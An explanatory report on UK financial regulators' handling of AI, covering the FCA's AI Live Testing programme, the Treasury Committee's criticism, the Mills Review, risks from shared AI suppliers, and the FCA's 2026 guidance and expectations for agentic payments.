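A live test can measure the false alarm rate reasonably well. With 5,000 sales, a rate of 2% would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within 0.4 percentage points. The same test would contain only about five laundering cases. Even if the tool caught all five, it might not be very good, because a tool that detects 55% of cases would catch all five about one time in 20.

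In practice, nobody would know there were five cases to find. In the larger example, staff rechecking unflagged sales at random would have to examine nearly 10,000 to expect to find one missed case. Testers therefore have to add realistic fictional cases to estimate how well the tool detects laundering. These show whether the tool recognises methods the testers already know, but both the tool and the testers could miss a new one.

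Coadjute has linked its test to a change in who supervises lawyers for anti-money-laundering (AML) purposes. In October 2025 the government decided to make the FCA the single AML supervisor for professional services firms. The FCA will take over this work from bodies such as the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and some of it from HM Revenue and Customs. Mortgage Soup's *Coadjute joins FCA AI testing programme as conveyancers face tougher AML regime* reports that conveyancers expect closer scrutiny of whether their controls work in practice, especially on source of funds and source of wealth.

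The transfer is further off than Coadjute's publicity might suggest. According to EconoTimes, the FCA expects it to begin in autumn 2028 and finish around 2030, and estimates that it will affect about 60,000 businesses and sole practitioners. An economic crime levy on firms will pay for the initial work, and fees on the supervised businesses will follow. Coadjute's test is due to end almost two years before the transfer starts.

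The FCA may still learn something useful for its new role, such as how many false alarms a small law firm can handle before its staff stop reading them carefully. Coadjute gets to work with its customers' future supervisor. The programme does not certify products, so conveyancers have no guarantee that the FCA will accept Coadjute's checks in 2028.

### Barclays, UBS, Aereve and Palindrome

The FCA has not said what Barclays or UBS is testing, and their businesses are too varied for a useful guess. Reuters reports that Barclays, like Lloyds and HSBC, has increased its investment in financial advice, so targeted support is plausible. Barclays also processes payments and has to screen its customers, so agentic payments and money-laundering detection are plausible too. UBS is best known for managing wealthy clients' money and for investment banking, which both involve KYC checks as well as investment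 decisions.

Aereve, a more specialised firm, makes software that checks names against lists of people under sanctions, politicians and others who need closer scrutiny. It is a Portuguese company with a regional headquarters in Hong Kong, founded in late 2020 by Andre Leung and Arnold Chan, according to *Driving a New Era of Regulatory Technology* (2023), a profile by the Hong Kong government agency InvestHK. Regulation Asia's *Aereve recognised as rising star for sanctions name screening solution* highlights the company's ability to compare names in Chinese characters as well as in the Latin alphabet.

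This is useful because converting Chinese names into Latin letters loses information. The common surname 陳 may appear as Chen, Chan or Tan, depending on the language or dialect of the person who wrote it down, so a program that compares only Latin spellings could fail to connect two records of the same person. Many different Chinese names also become "Li Wei" in Latin letters, so a bank that screened for one Li Wei would flag many innocent people. Comparing the original characters, along with dates of birth and other details, would reduce both errors.

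Both KYC and money-laundering detection would suit Aereve, but its product descriptions predate the cohort and do not establish what it is testing. If it is testing name screening, the false-alarm problem in Coadjute's example also applies, and Aereve would also have to compare error rates across languages.

Palindrome is harder to identify. The FCA gives only the name, which also appears among the respondents to its 2025 consultation. The most likely match is *Palindrome AI*, a Unity Wealth product listed in Microsoft's software marketplace, though neither the FCA's material nor the listing confirms this. Unity Wealth offers an agentic platform for wealth managers and private banks that automates administration and speeds up taking on new clients.

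A wealth manager taking on a client has to run KYC checks and find out how much investment risk the client can bear, and an agent could help with either task. It could miss a sanctions match, which could put the firm in breach of the law, or get a risk profile wrong, which could put a retired client's savings into volatile shares. Outsiders cannot tell which errors the FCA and Advai should be looking for without knowing which task is being tested.

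### Small language models and neurosymbolic AI

The FCA names two less familiar technologies in the cohort, small language models and neurosymbolic AI, but does not say which firms use them. Either could support any of the five uses.

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values adjusted during training. If each parameter takes two bytes to store, a model with 3 billion needs about 6 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop can provide. A model with 500 billion needs about 1,000 gigabytes, spread across several specialised processors. There is no official size limit for a "small" model.

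A financial firm might choose a small model because the firm can run it on its own computers. The firm then doesn't have to send customers' bank statements to an outside AI company, and it can keep using the exact version it tested. Respondents to the 2025 consultation complained that suppliers change large models without telling users. Small models also cost less to run, which is important for a tool that reads thousands of documents a day.

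The usual drawback of a specialised model is its narrower ability. Aveni, a British company outside the cohort, built its financial model by keeping relevant financial knowledge and removing the rest, according to FF News. Such a model may answer routine pension questions well but struggle when a customer mentions a divorce in another country. Tests therefore need to include questions outside its specialism, to check that it refers them to a person when it should.

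In neurosymbolic AI, the neural network interprets language and finds patterns, while the logical part follows rules exactly. *Neurosymbolic AI*, a webinar introduction from the software company Red Hat, gives the example of a manager building a portfolio for a pension fund. The neural part could read the fund's investment guidelines, and the logical part could check that the portfolio obeys them. PYMNTS's *Startup Brings Mathematical Precision to Amazon's Gen AI* describes Imandra, a company founded in 2014 to apply neurosymbolic AI to finance.

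In targeted support, a language model could turn a customer's message into a short list of facts, such as age, savings and when the customer needs the money. A separate rule might then prevent the program from suggesting shares to anyone who needs the money within five years. The firm could show the FCA this rule and prove that the program always applies it, which it could not do with a language model alone.

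That proof covers only what happens after the model has read the message. If a customer writes that they need the money in "a year or so" and the model records ten years, the software will apply the rule correctly and still approve a harmful suggestion. If a model reads each of five facts correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right for only about 95% of customers. A firm using this method would need to test how accurately the model reads messages separately from the rules, and might ask customers to confirm the facts before the software acts on them.

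## The argument over whether existing rules are enough

On 3 December 2025, the day the FCA named its first cohort, Nikhil Rathi spoke at the Financial Times Global Banking Summit (covered in GRIP's *Rathi's "mark II" agenda*). He repeated that the FCA would write no AI-specific rules, the policy he had set out to the Prime Minister in January, and explained how it would enforce its existing rules. It would intervene only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with", according to *AI regulation in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP. Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025) quotes him as saying that the FCA would not "come after you every time something goes wrong".

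Rathi's phrase requires both that the failure be serious and that the firm have left it unrepaired. Suppose two lenders' models each wrongly refuse 500 applicants. One lender notices within a week and reconsiders every case, while the other ignores complaints for a year. Only the first could reasonably expect leniency, but most real cases would fall between the two. A conference remark also does not bind the FCA as a waiver or a rule would, so it gives firms less protection than the safe harbour a few of them had requested.

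### The Treasury Committee's criticism

Seven weeks later the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the regulators of doing too little. The committee, which scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, had opened an inquiry in February 2025. It took evidence from trade bodies for banks, insurers and financial markets on 7 May (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025) and from three academics in June.

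The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) appeared on 20 January. It expressed concern that the regulators were not "doing enough" about AI and were exposing the public and the financial system to harm, according to HFW's *AI in financial services* (2026), another law firm's briefing. The committee called their approach "wait and see". It made three main requests:

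- The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable when it causes harm.
- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests designed around AI.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

A critical third party is a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, the FCA, the Bank and the PRA can directly oversee the services it provides to the sector.

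The MPs wanted the authorities to explain the existing rules and use their existing powers sooner, and none of their requests needed a new law.

The committee published the replies on 16 April 2026, five days before the FCA named its second cohort. Wiles (2026) reports in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* that all three authorities rejected the label. The Treasury said it supported safe adoption, not adoption at any cost. The FCA pointed to its contact with firms, its sandboxes and live testing.

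Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury was still gathering evidence on critical third parties and expected to make its first decisions in 2026. The FCA said an update it published in 2024 had already set out how the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR apply to AI. The Bank was working with foreign authorities on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when the agents might all buy or sell together and worsen a market shock. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

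AI Live Testing is a good answer to the charge that the FCA is passive, since the regulator examines applications alongside firms. In April 2026 it was a weaker answer to the charge that consumers were at risk, because the programme had admitted seven firms and published no results, and so provided no evidence that the existing rules were protecting anyone. The FCA met the request for guidance in October, about ten weeks before the committee's deadline.

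### The Mills Review

The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The public could respond to an engagement paper from 26 January to 24 February (FCA, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, 2026). Mills drew on 140 written submissions and published the results on 6 July.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concludes that the regulatory framework "remains sound" and that nobody should rush to write rules. Mills is not a neutral judge, since he helped to build the Consumer Duty and says in his foreword that he is proud of it. The body of the review is more critical than its headline conclusion, and describes in some detail where the framework is likely to stop working well.

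His seven recommendations are for the FCA's board and executive to accept or reject.

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter | Study how people use general-purpose AI for financial decisions, and decide whether guidance or the law should change |
| Strengthen system-wide coordination and oversight | Settle which authority watches which risk, and plan a joint response to AI incidents that affect several firms |
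| Monitor the move to autonomous AI and adapt the framework | Explain how the Consumer Duty and senior managers' duties apply as AI acts more independently |
| Scale up the AI Lab | Assess AI models as well as systems, with most attention to new and more capable ones |
| Enable the foundations for agentic finance | Set expectations for an AI agent's identity, authority and accountability |
| Build an AI-enabled supervisory model | Use AI to compare outcomes across firms in near real time, while people decide when to intervene |
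| Develop a public-interest financial capability service | Give consumers free AI-based information and guidance |

A&O Shearman doubts that Mills has made the business case for the free service, which would need some kind of public funding.

AI Live Testing examines a complete system in one firm. With the AI Lab recommendation, Mills wants the FCA to understand the underlying models too, so that it does not rely solely on what firms and AI developers say about them. He adds that this work should not become certification or duplicate existing tests.

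The FCA welcomed the review on the day it appeared. Its chair, Ashley Alder, said that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had been "critical" to keeping pace with AI, and that the recommendations would build on work such as the testing of firms' AI.

### Five levels of autonomy

Mills judges each part of the framework by how much people delegate to AI, using a scale of five levels, each named after the role left to the human. The Senior Managers Regime is the half of the SM&CR that covers the most senior staff. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep important services running.

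| Level and human role | Senior Managers Regime | Consumer Duty | Operational resilience | Regulatory perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator: uses AI as a tool | Works | Works | More complex | Works |
| 2. Collaborator: works together with AI | Works | Works | More complex | More complex |
| 3. Consultant: decides after AI recommends | Works | Works | More complex | Emerging pressure |
| 4. Approver: authorises what AI has prepared | More complex | More complex | Pressure | Pressure |
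| 5. Observer: monitors AI that acts within limits | Pressure | Pressure | Possible failure across the system | Possible mismatch |

The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which the FCA cites most often, remain adequate longest. The parts of the framework that cover shared suppliers and companies outside the FCA's reach come under strain sooner, so looking only at the Duty and the Senior Managers Regime would give too favourable a picture of the whole.

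A senior manager remains accountable for an AI system but may be unable to show "meaningful human control" over it when it acts continuously and changes over time. Firms wanted Mills to provide clearer guidance on the "reasonable steps" the regime requires, but did not ask for the regime itself to be changed. Some had made the same complaint to the FCA in 2025. Mills suggests that better testing tools, or future models that are easier to understand, could ease the problem of showing control.

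Consent poses a problem for the Consumer Duty. Suppose a customer agrees in January to let an agent move her savings to whichever account pays the most. By June the agent has moved the money 30 times, most recently into an account with a penalty for early withdrawal. She understood the original arrangement but has probably not followed each move, and she may discover the penalty only when she needs the money. Mills warns that one-off consent may be insufficient for this kind of service and that customers may lose out before they notice anything wrong.

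The known tests in the second cohort are at different levels on this scale. Targeted support at Scottish Widows appears to belong at level 3, because the saver decides whether to follow the suggestion, and Mills expects the Duty to work at that level. GoCardless's payments would be at level 4 if the customer approves each one and at level 5 if the agent pays on its own within set limits. The GoCardless test is therefore more likely to expose a gap in the rules.

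### Chatbots outside the perimeter

The regulatory perimeter determines which activities a business needs FCA authorisation to carry out. The Treasury defines it, and the FCA can recommend changes. It depends on what a business does, regardless of the technology it uses, so a bank that gives investment advice through an AI tool faces the same tests as one that employs human advisers.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to fit into the existing rules. In research for the Mills Review, about 26% of people said they trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few knew that they might have no formal way to seek compensation. A saver can tell a chatbot about her salary, mortgage and retirement plans and get a recommendation based on all of them. Targeted support from regulated firms cannot be that personal, though it may give her more protection. Firms told the review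 that this limit puts them at a disadvantage.

Mills recommends that the FCA consider reviewing the perimeter within three to six months of his report, or between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027. The review would examine what people use these tools for, whether users are harmed, and when a conversation legally becomes advice or a financial promotion. The FCA could then amend its guidance, recommend a change to the perimeter or leave things as they are. A&O Shearman treats the review as certain to happen, but Mills's wording leaves that decision to the FCA.

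In the longer term, he suggests that the FCA ask the government for more power. One possibility is a stronger version of the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under regulation without requiring full authorisation. Another is giving the FCA direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which the Competition and Markets Authority now enforces.

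### The Treasury's plan and the FCA's October position

Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, published HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) eight days after the Mills Review. The government drew it up with two "AI Champions" from the industry: Harriet Rees, chief information officer at Starling Bank, and Rohit Dhawan, head of AI and advanced analytics at Lloyds Banking Group. Reeves had left the post by 22 July, when techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) described the plan's contents. In November the Treasury reappointed both champions to coordinate the work into 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026).

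Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) explains that, according to the plan, firms strongly prefer the regulators' current approach to a new AI-specific regime. A&O Shearman's *Financial services AI adoption plan* (2026) says the plan instead criticises how hard the rules are to find and apply, and proposes a single authoritative source of guidance from all the regulators. Such guidance would help with data protection and equality law questions, which AI Live Testing cannot settle.

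Retail Banker International's *UK financial services AI adoption plan* reports two further proposals, both about suppliers. The plan asks the authorities to move more quickly on critical third parties, as the MPs had asked them to in January. It also encourages the industry to explore a voluntary assurance framework for AI that firms buy from others. The framework could spare 50 banks from each having to investigate the same model, but a supplier that prefers to keep its methods secret could decline to take part.

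The UK government (2026) accepted the recommendations addressed to it and said it would consider them alongside Mills's. The champions know the practical obstacles well, but their views on whether their own industry needs stricter rules deserve some caution. Both work for banks that would have to comply with any new regime, and Dhawan's employer owns Scottish Widows, a member of both AI Live Testing cohorts.

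On 22 October, three days after the FCA published its guidance, its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would still not advocate legislative change on AI despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

That position is hard to fully reconcile with the Mills Review. The FCA can explain the Consumer Duty and study the perimeter without Parliament, but direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act would presumably need a change in the law. Unless the FCA changes its position, it will have to manage without those powers or wait for the government to offer them.

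The FCA could also add new requirements without seeking legislation. It plans a framework for agentic finance, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). One of Mills's options for it is a protocol that "firms would need to follow" when they build agents. Firms might struggle to distinguish such a protocol from an AI-specific rule.

### The case on each side

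Supporters of the current approach argue that legislation is too slow. In a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) says that technology moves much faster than many kinds of regulation and that legislation "will never keep up". His example is Buy Now Pay Later, the short-term credit that shops offer at the checkout, which took about six years to come within the FCA's perimeter. He had said the previous December that the frontier of AI moves every three to six months, which would mean 12 to 24 moves in six years.

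Supporters of the existing rules also argue that broad duties cover more than detailed rules can. A rule about chatbots written in 2023 might not have covered agents that make payments, whereas the Consumer Duty applies to both. The Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, welcomed the Treasury Committee's report but saw no need for AI-specific regulation, saying the risks "can be addressed through good governance and processes". UK Finance, which represents more than 300 firms, opened its evidence to the committee with the benefits of AI, including "more effective prevention of fraud and other crime" and better risk management and compliance (UK Finance, 2025).

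Critics can also use the Buy Now Pay Later example to argue for new rules. Rathi says the FCA did not wait six years to intervene, but for years it had to deal with a fast-growing form of credit without its usual powers. If legislation is slow, that is a reason to start legislating early. Rathi accepts that some areas "will still need detailed rules".

Uncertainty about what broad duties require can also harm customers. If a firm misjudges what the Consumer Duty requires of an AI tool, the mistake may become apparent only after the tool has harmed people, and the FCA has said it will reserve action for egregious failures. A more specific rule might have prevented the harm, but it might equally have required a safeguard that the next generation of models made useless, so the argument is difficult to settle in general.

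Consumers seem to want protection more than speed. A&O Shearman reports that in a survey of more than 5,000 people for the Mills Review, 67% were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong with AI in financial services, and 68% about misuse of their data. Protection if something goes wrong was also the factor most likely to affect whether they would use such services, chosen by 32%. The survey does not show whether this protection should come from new rules or from better use of existing ones. A fifth of respondents said they were likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set, so there is also demand for services that strict rules might delay.

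The two sides disagree less about firms' own use of AI than their language suggests. The committee, the Mills Review and the Treasury's plan all asked for clearer explanations of existing rules. That is probably enough where a person still makes the decision. The argument for new powers is much stronger in the case of a chatbot company that the FCA does not regulate, or a model developer whose fault affects 50 banks at once, because more guidance for banks will do nothing about either.

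### What live testing can add

AI Live Testing can supply evidence about particular rules, because the help a firm needs before it can run its test indicates what kind of problem a rule has. If the FCA only has to explain how the rule applies, the rule may be adequate but unclear. If the FCA has to waive or modify it, the rule fits the technology badly. If the obstacle is legislation the FCA cannot change, the case for asking Parliament to amend it becomes stronger.

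GoCardless could provide such a case, because it is unclear how the rules on customer authentication apply to AI agents. Guidance that allowed GoCardless to go ahead safely would support the FCA's position. If it turned out that no reading of the rules allows this, the critics would have a stronger argument and could ask for something more precise than "AI regulation".

The participants are a favourable sample, though, because they volunteered, the FCA chose them, and they can consult the FCA and Advai. If they comply with the Consumer Duty, that shows the Duty can work for firms with this much help. It is weaker evidence for a small lender that buys a similar tool and has only published guidance to rely on. The cohort also includes none of the companies behind the best-known chatbots, so its tests provide little evidence about the regulatory perimeter.

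The programme's timing also limits its influence on public debate. The evaluation is not due until early 2027, and the period Mills proposed for the perimeter review ends on 6 January. Officials can use what they have learned from the firms before then, but MPs and consumer groups may have to argue about the perimeter without seeing it.

### Risks from shared suppliers

No test inside one firm can show what happens when many firms depend on the same model. Mills describes three such risks. An outage or security breach at one supplier could affect all the firms it supplies at once. Firms with similar models could make the same decisions, amplifying a market fall or cutting off the same group of customers. Regulators may not know how many firms rely on a supplier until something goes wrong.

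Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants. If they use different models whose mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one creditworthy applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model with the same data and cutoff, all five will refuse one in ten. A live test at any one lender would find a 10% error rate in both cases, so it could not show whether a wrongly refused borrower can get a loan elsewhere.

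A fault can also be too small for any one firm to notice. Mills warns that when a widely used model changes, firms may see "only marginal signals". Suppose 40 lenders use the same model, and each normally refuses 40% of the 2,000 applications it receives a month. An update from the supplier then raises the refusal rate to 41.5%.

| | One lender | All 40 lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly applications | 2,000 | 80,000 |
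| Refusals expected before the update | 800 | 32,000 |
| Usual range (95% of months) | 757 to 843 | 31,728 to 32,272 |
| Refusals after the update | 830 | 33,200 |

A lender that saw 830 refusals would have no reason to investigate, because chance often produces a month like that. The combined figure is far outside the usual range and means 1,200 extra refusals a month. A weaker economy could also raise refusals everywhere, so the FCA would need to compare these lenders with others that use different models.

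To notice that a model has failed across a market, the FCA would need regular, comparable data from many firms and a record of which model each one uses. Mills's proposal for AI-enabled supervision depends on such data. AI Live Testing collects detailed information from a few firms, which helps to explain why a model fails but not to detect failures across a market. In June Rathi acknowledged that there would be risks "no one firm, regulator or sector can fully see", and called for firms to map their dependence on AI suppliers and for better information sharing.

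Designating a large AI supplier as a critical third party would let regulators question it directly about outages and security. The designation might not cover the faulty update in this example, because the regime deals only with systemic risks. Wrongly refusing 1,200 people a month is serious for them but hardly threatens the stability of the financial system. Mills therefore suggests that the FCA consider asking the government to extend its powers under the regime. That request would be hard to reconcile with the position Woodroffe described in October.

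## The guidance the FCA published in autumn 2026

On 19 October 2026, the FCA responded to the calls for clearer explanations by publishing *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*. It took its examples from contact with industry, supervision of firms and the AI Lab, including AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. In November it added a platform of AI adoption examples and a page of expectations for agentic AI. It updated the October guidance on 1 December.

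Live testing was only one source for the guidance. Supervisors also deal with firms that have had no help from the FCA or Advai, and are more likely to see ordinary weaknesses. By October the first cohort had been at work for a year and the second for about six months. The FCA (2025) had said before the pilot began that insights from it might inform other publications.

The trade publication FOW (2026) reports that the FCA also surveyed firms online, through its AI Input Zone, until 19 June. Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, wanted to hear what was working, where firms were struggling and where they needed more clarity. The FCA was already discussing with firms how to oversee AI systems, explain their decisions and treat vulnerable customers fairly. In May, it had used the same format of good and poor practice to publish findings from a review of sanctions controls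 at more than 150 firms.

### Legal standing

The October examples add no new requirements, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). They illustrate firms' existing duties, so a firm that departs from an example is in breach only if it breaks the underlying rule.

If the FCA praised a bank for checking its chatbot's answers every week, a building society that checked its own chatbot once a month would not be breaking any rule. But if the building society's chatbot then misled 300 customers a week for three weeks before anyone noticed, the FCA could act under the Consumer Duty, and the building society would have to explain why it thought monthly checks were enough. The published example would make that explanation harder, though it would not decide the case.

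The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) predicted this effect before the guidance appeared. It expected the FCA's idea of good practice to influence the questions supervisors ask, and boards, lawyers and compliance teams to use the examples as a reference point. Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the good and poor practices, and to be ready with evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

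Some firms had asked for this kind of help. In its response to the Mills Review, the industry body TheCityUK said some members saw value in non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios. Others wanted the FCA to clarify its rules further only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem. Their caution is understandable, because a compliance department may treat an optional example as compulsory if it expects a supervisor to ask about it.

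Other lawyers expect the FCA to go beyond asking questions. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports their warning that supervision and enforcement may follow failings that the regulator has detected at more than 200 firms. These failings may include weaknesses in practice that do not breach any rule. The warning also seems to conflict with Rathi's assurance in December 2025 that the FCA would act only on egregious failures that firms had not dealt with. The two may be compatible, because a firm that repeats a published mistake will find it harder to claim that it has dealt with the problem.

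The guidance covers only the FCA's own requirements. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, counted five bodies that had produced material relevant to AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools.

### Results for different customers

According to Latham & Watkins, the guidance concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. EconoTimes mentions a practical topic in each area: testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility, and preparing for disruption.

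A hypothetical travel insurer illustrates these subjects. It uses an AI assistant, built on another company's model, to handle 10,000 claims a month. About 1,000 come from vulnerable customers, such as people seriously ill abroad. The assistant asks for documents, settles simple claims and passes the rest to staff.

Each month, the insurer's board sees only the overall share of customers who give up before finishing a claim. Nobody is worried by the figure of 9.7%, although 25% of vulnerable customers give up, compared with 8% of other customers. The insurer would need to report the two groups separately, find out why people stop, and offer struggling customers a human claims handler earlier.

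The insurer can do this only for customers it knows to be vulnerable. If its records identify 400 of the 1,000 vulnerable customers, it will count about 100 who gave up, when the true number is 250. A firm that relies on customers to declare an illness or disability will underestimate the harm. The insurer could phone a random sample of everyone who abandoned a claim and ask what went wrong.

Testing the remedy is easier than finding the problem. Suppose the insurer adds a prominent button for reaching a person, and the next month the share of the 400 known vulnerable customers who give up falls from 25% to 15%. That is 40 fewer people, a larger drop than chance would normally produce. The insurer should still check that customers who complete their claims receive the right payment.

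### Somebody who can switch it off

The travel insurer's data team chose the AI assistant, the claims department uses it and the supplier maintains it. On a Friday evening, a claims handler notices that the assistant has started rejecting valid hospital bills, about 40 a day. The handler has no authority to stop it. The committee with that authority meets six days later, by which time the assistant has wrongly rejected about 240 claims.

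Assigning responsibility properly would mean naming one senior manager for the assistant and a deputy for evenings and weekends, deciding in advance when they should suspend it, and telling the claims handler whom to call. A record of these decisions would also help the senior manager show that they took reasonable steps, as expected under the SM&CR. A general AI policy would not have helped on that Friday, and the autumn survey of firms suggests that policies are far more common than ongoing monitoring.

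A separate FCA publication in September discussed firms' use of frontier AI, the most capable models, to look for security weaknesses in their own computer systems. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to consider who owns decisions about this use, and that firms still regard human oversight as critical. The FCA stressed that a firm must be able to understand and act on what the model finds. If a model flags 600 weaknesses and staff can fix 50 a month, fixing them all will take a year, so somebody has to decide which to fix first. Somebody with specialist knowledge also has to check that the weaknesses are real.

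### Suppliers and disruption

The FCA sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Firms remain responsible for AI services that other companies supply. Overreliance could mean accepting a supplier's assurances without checking them, or being unable to work when the supplier's service fails, and the travel insurer is exposed to both.

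The insurer could check the supplier's assurances by keeping a few hundred past claims with known correct outcomes and running them through each new version of the model. This would not require the supplier to reveal how the model works. The test would catch only the kinds of problem found in the old claims, so the insurer would need to add new cases as treatments, prices and types of fraud change. It would also need a contract that obliges the supplier to announce updates, so that it knows when to run the test.

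Outages need a different plan. A supplier's service that works 99.5% of the time will be unavailable for about 44 hours a year. The insurer receives about 330 claims a day. If it has kept only four experienced handlers, who can each process 30 claims a day, a three-day outage will leave about 640 claims waiting. Some will be from people whose hospital requires payment before treatment.

The insurer could train other employees to help, rehearse a day without the assistant and give medical emergencies priority. A backup supplier would also help, unless it failed at the same time. Two services that are each down 0.5% of the time would both be down for about 13 minutes a year if their failures were independent. But if they run in the same data centre, one power cut could stop both.

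The FCA already knew that firms had difficulty overseeing suppliers. In April it published findings from its engagement with around 140 firms during 2025, which MLex reported in *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). Firms found it hard to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fitted their own limits on risk. The April publication also added no new expectations.

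In the 2025 consultation, a few respondents asked the FCA to work out what a firm must do when its supplier will not disclose enough information. Restating that the firm is responsible makes clear who will answer to the regulator, but does not help the firm get the information. A large bank may be able to insist on better terms, while a small insurer may have to choose between testing the product from the outside and not buying it.

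### Rusu's speech on 19 October

Rusu (2026) gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series on the day the guidance appeared. She wanted the companies behind general-purpose AI tools, which the FCA does not regulate, to attach "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to any financial information or advice the tools produce. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports that she warned the boundary between regulated and unregulated advice from AI tools was blurring.

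Two FCA surveys reported by EconoTimes suggest that many consumers do not know where that boundary lies. In July the regulator surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. The respondents were all young and already interested in investing, so these percentages may not hold for the wider public.

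The other survey, conducted in April among 5,026 consumers of retail financial services, described a person who takes investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% of respondents correctly answered that this person would have no formal route to recourse.

A disclaimer could correct the belief that an answer is regulated. It would not help a saver who has already lost money, and people soon stop reading a warning that appears under every answer. The FCA also has little power to require disclaimers, since it regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit. It set no deadline for adding them.

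Rusu also said that reporting of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses, a proposal that could matter more to regulated firms. Near misses are useful because they reveal a weakness before it does harm. For example, if a spending limit blocks an AI agent from paying a £90 bill as £9,000, no customer loses anything, but other firms using the same agent would want to know.

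Some respondents to the 2025 consultation had proposed something similar, a repository of AI incidents that the FCA would monitor. Rusu's idea also makes the lack of a safe harbour more important, because every near miss a firm reports is evidence of the firm's own weakness.

She also said that the FCA was working six of the Mills Review's seven recommendations into its current activities. EconoTimes does not identify the seventh, which is probably the free guidance service for consumers. Latham & Watkins reports that the FCA is becoming an "agentic regulator", which presumably means using AI agents in its own work, much as Mills had recommended for supervision.

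### What the FCA expects of agentic AI

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, addresses regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is already talking to companies that want to offer personal AI agents to UK consumers. The FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

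The page does not simply exempt general-purpose tools. A company may need authorisation because of what its agent does, even if it calls itself a technology provider. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that the assessment may need to change as a company adds functions to an existing product.

An agent that pays household bills could come to carry out several regulated activities as it gains functions. The activities in this table come from the FCA's list, as Albu reports it, but the functions are invented.

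| What the agent does | Activity that may need authorisation |
|---|---|
| Reminds the customer that an electricity bill is due | Probably none |
| Reads the customer's bank balance to see if there is enough money | Authorised information services |
| Pays the bill | Payment services |
| Shows an advertisement for a loan when the balance is low | Financial promotions |
| Arranges a loan to cover the bill | Credit broking |
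| Recommends selling particular investments to cover the bill | Financial advice |

A social media platform might launch the reminder in its messaging app and add a payment button six months later. Users would probably see the button as a small improvement, but the platform might have started a regulated business by adding it. The platform would need to check this first, and the FCA directs such companies to its support services for applicants. The FCA has said that it will use its powers if a company offers regulated services without authorisation. It has also repeated Rusu's request for disclaimers that the agent can make mistakes, and now wants AI providers to back them up with operational safeguards.

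If a bank offers the agent instead, the bank and its senior managers are responsible for compliance, whether they built the agent or bought it. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) makes this its headline. The bank has to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress.

The bank could start with the customer's permission. In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA describes several ways to give it, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within set limits. A household that chose to approve each of its ten monthly bills would do so 120 times a year, and might soon approve them without looking.

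Limits on what an agent can pay without approval save effort, but someone has to set them. If monthly electricity bills are normally distributed with a mean of £150 and a standard deviation of £25, about four correct bills a year would need approval under a £160 limit. Under a £200 limit, only about one correct bill every four years would need approval, but the agent could also pay a bill that was wrong by £40 without asking.

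No limit of this kind would stop a criminal who emails the agent a fake bill for £150 with new bank details. The bank could therefore require approval whenever the payee's account changes, whatever the amount. This would add a few approvals a year and deal with one of the more obvious tricks.

The expectation about stress is easy to overlook. If the supplier's service fails just after the agent sends a rent payment, the agent might have no record of the payment when the service returns, and could pay the rent twice. The bank can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and having ordinary software reject repeats. It also needs a way to tell customers which bills remain unpaid during an outage, because a late payment can bring a charge or damage a credit score.

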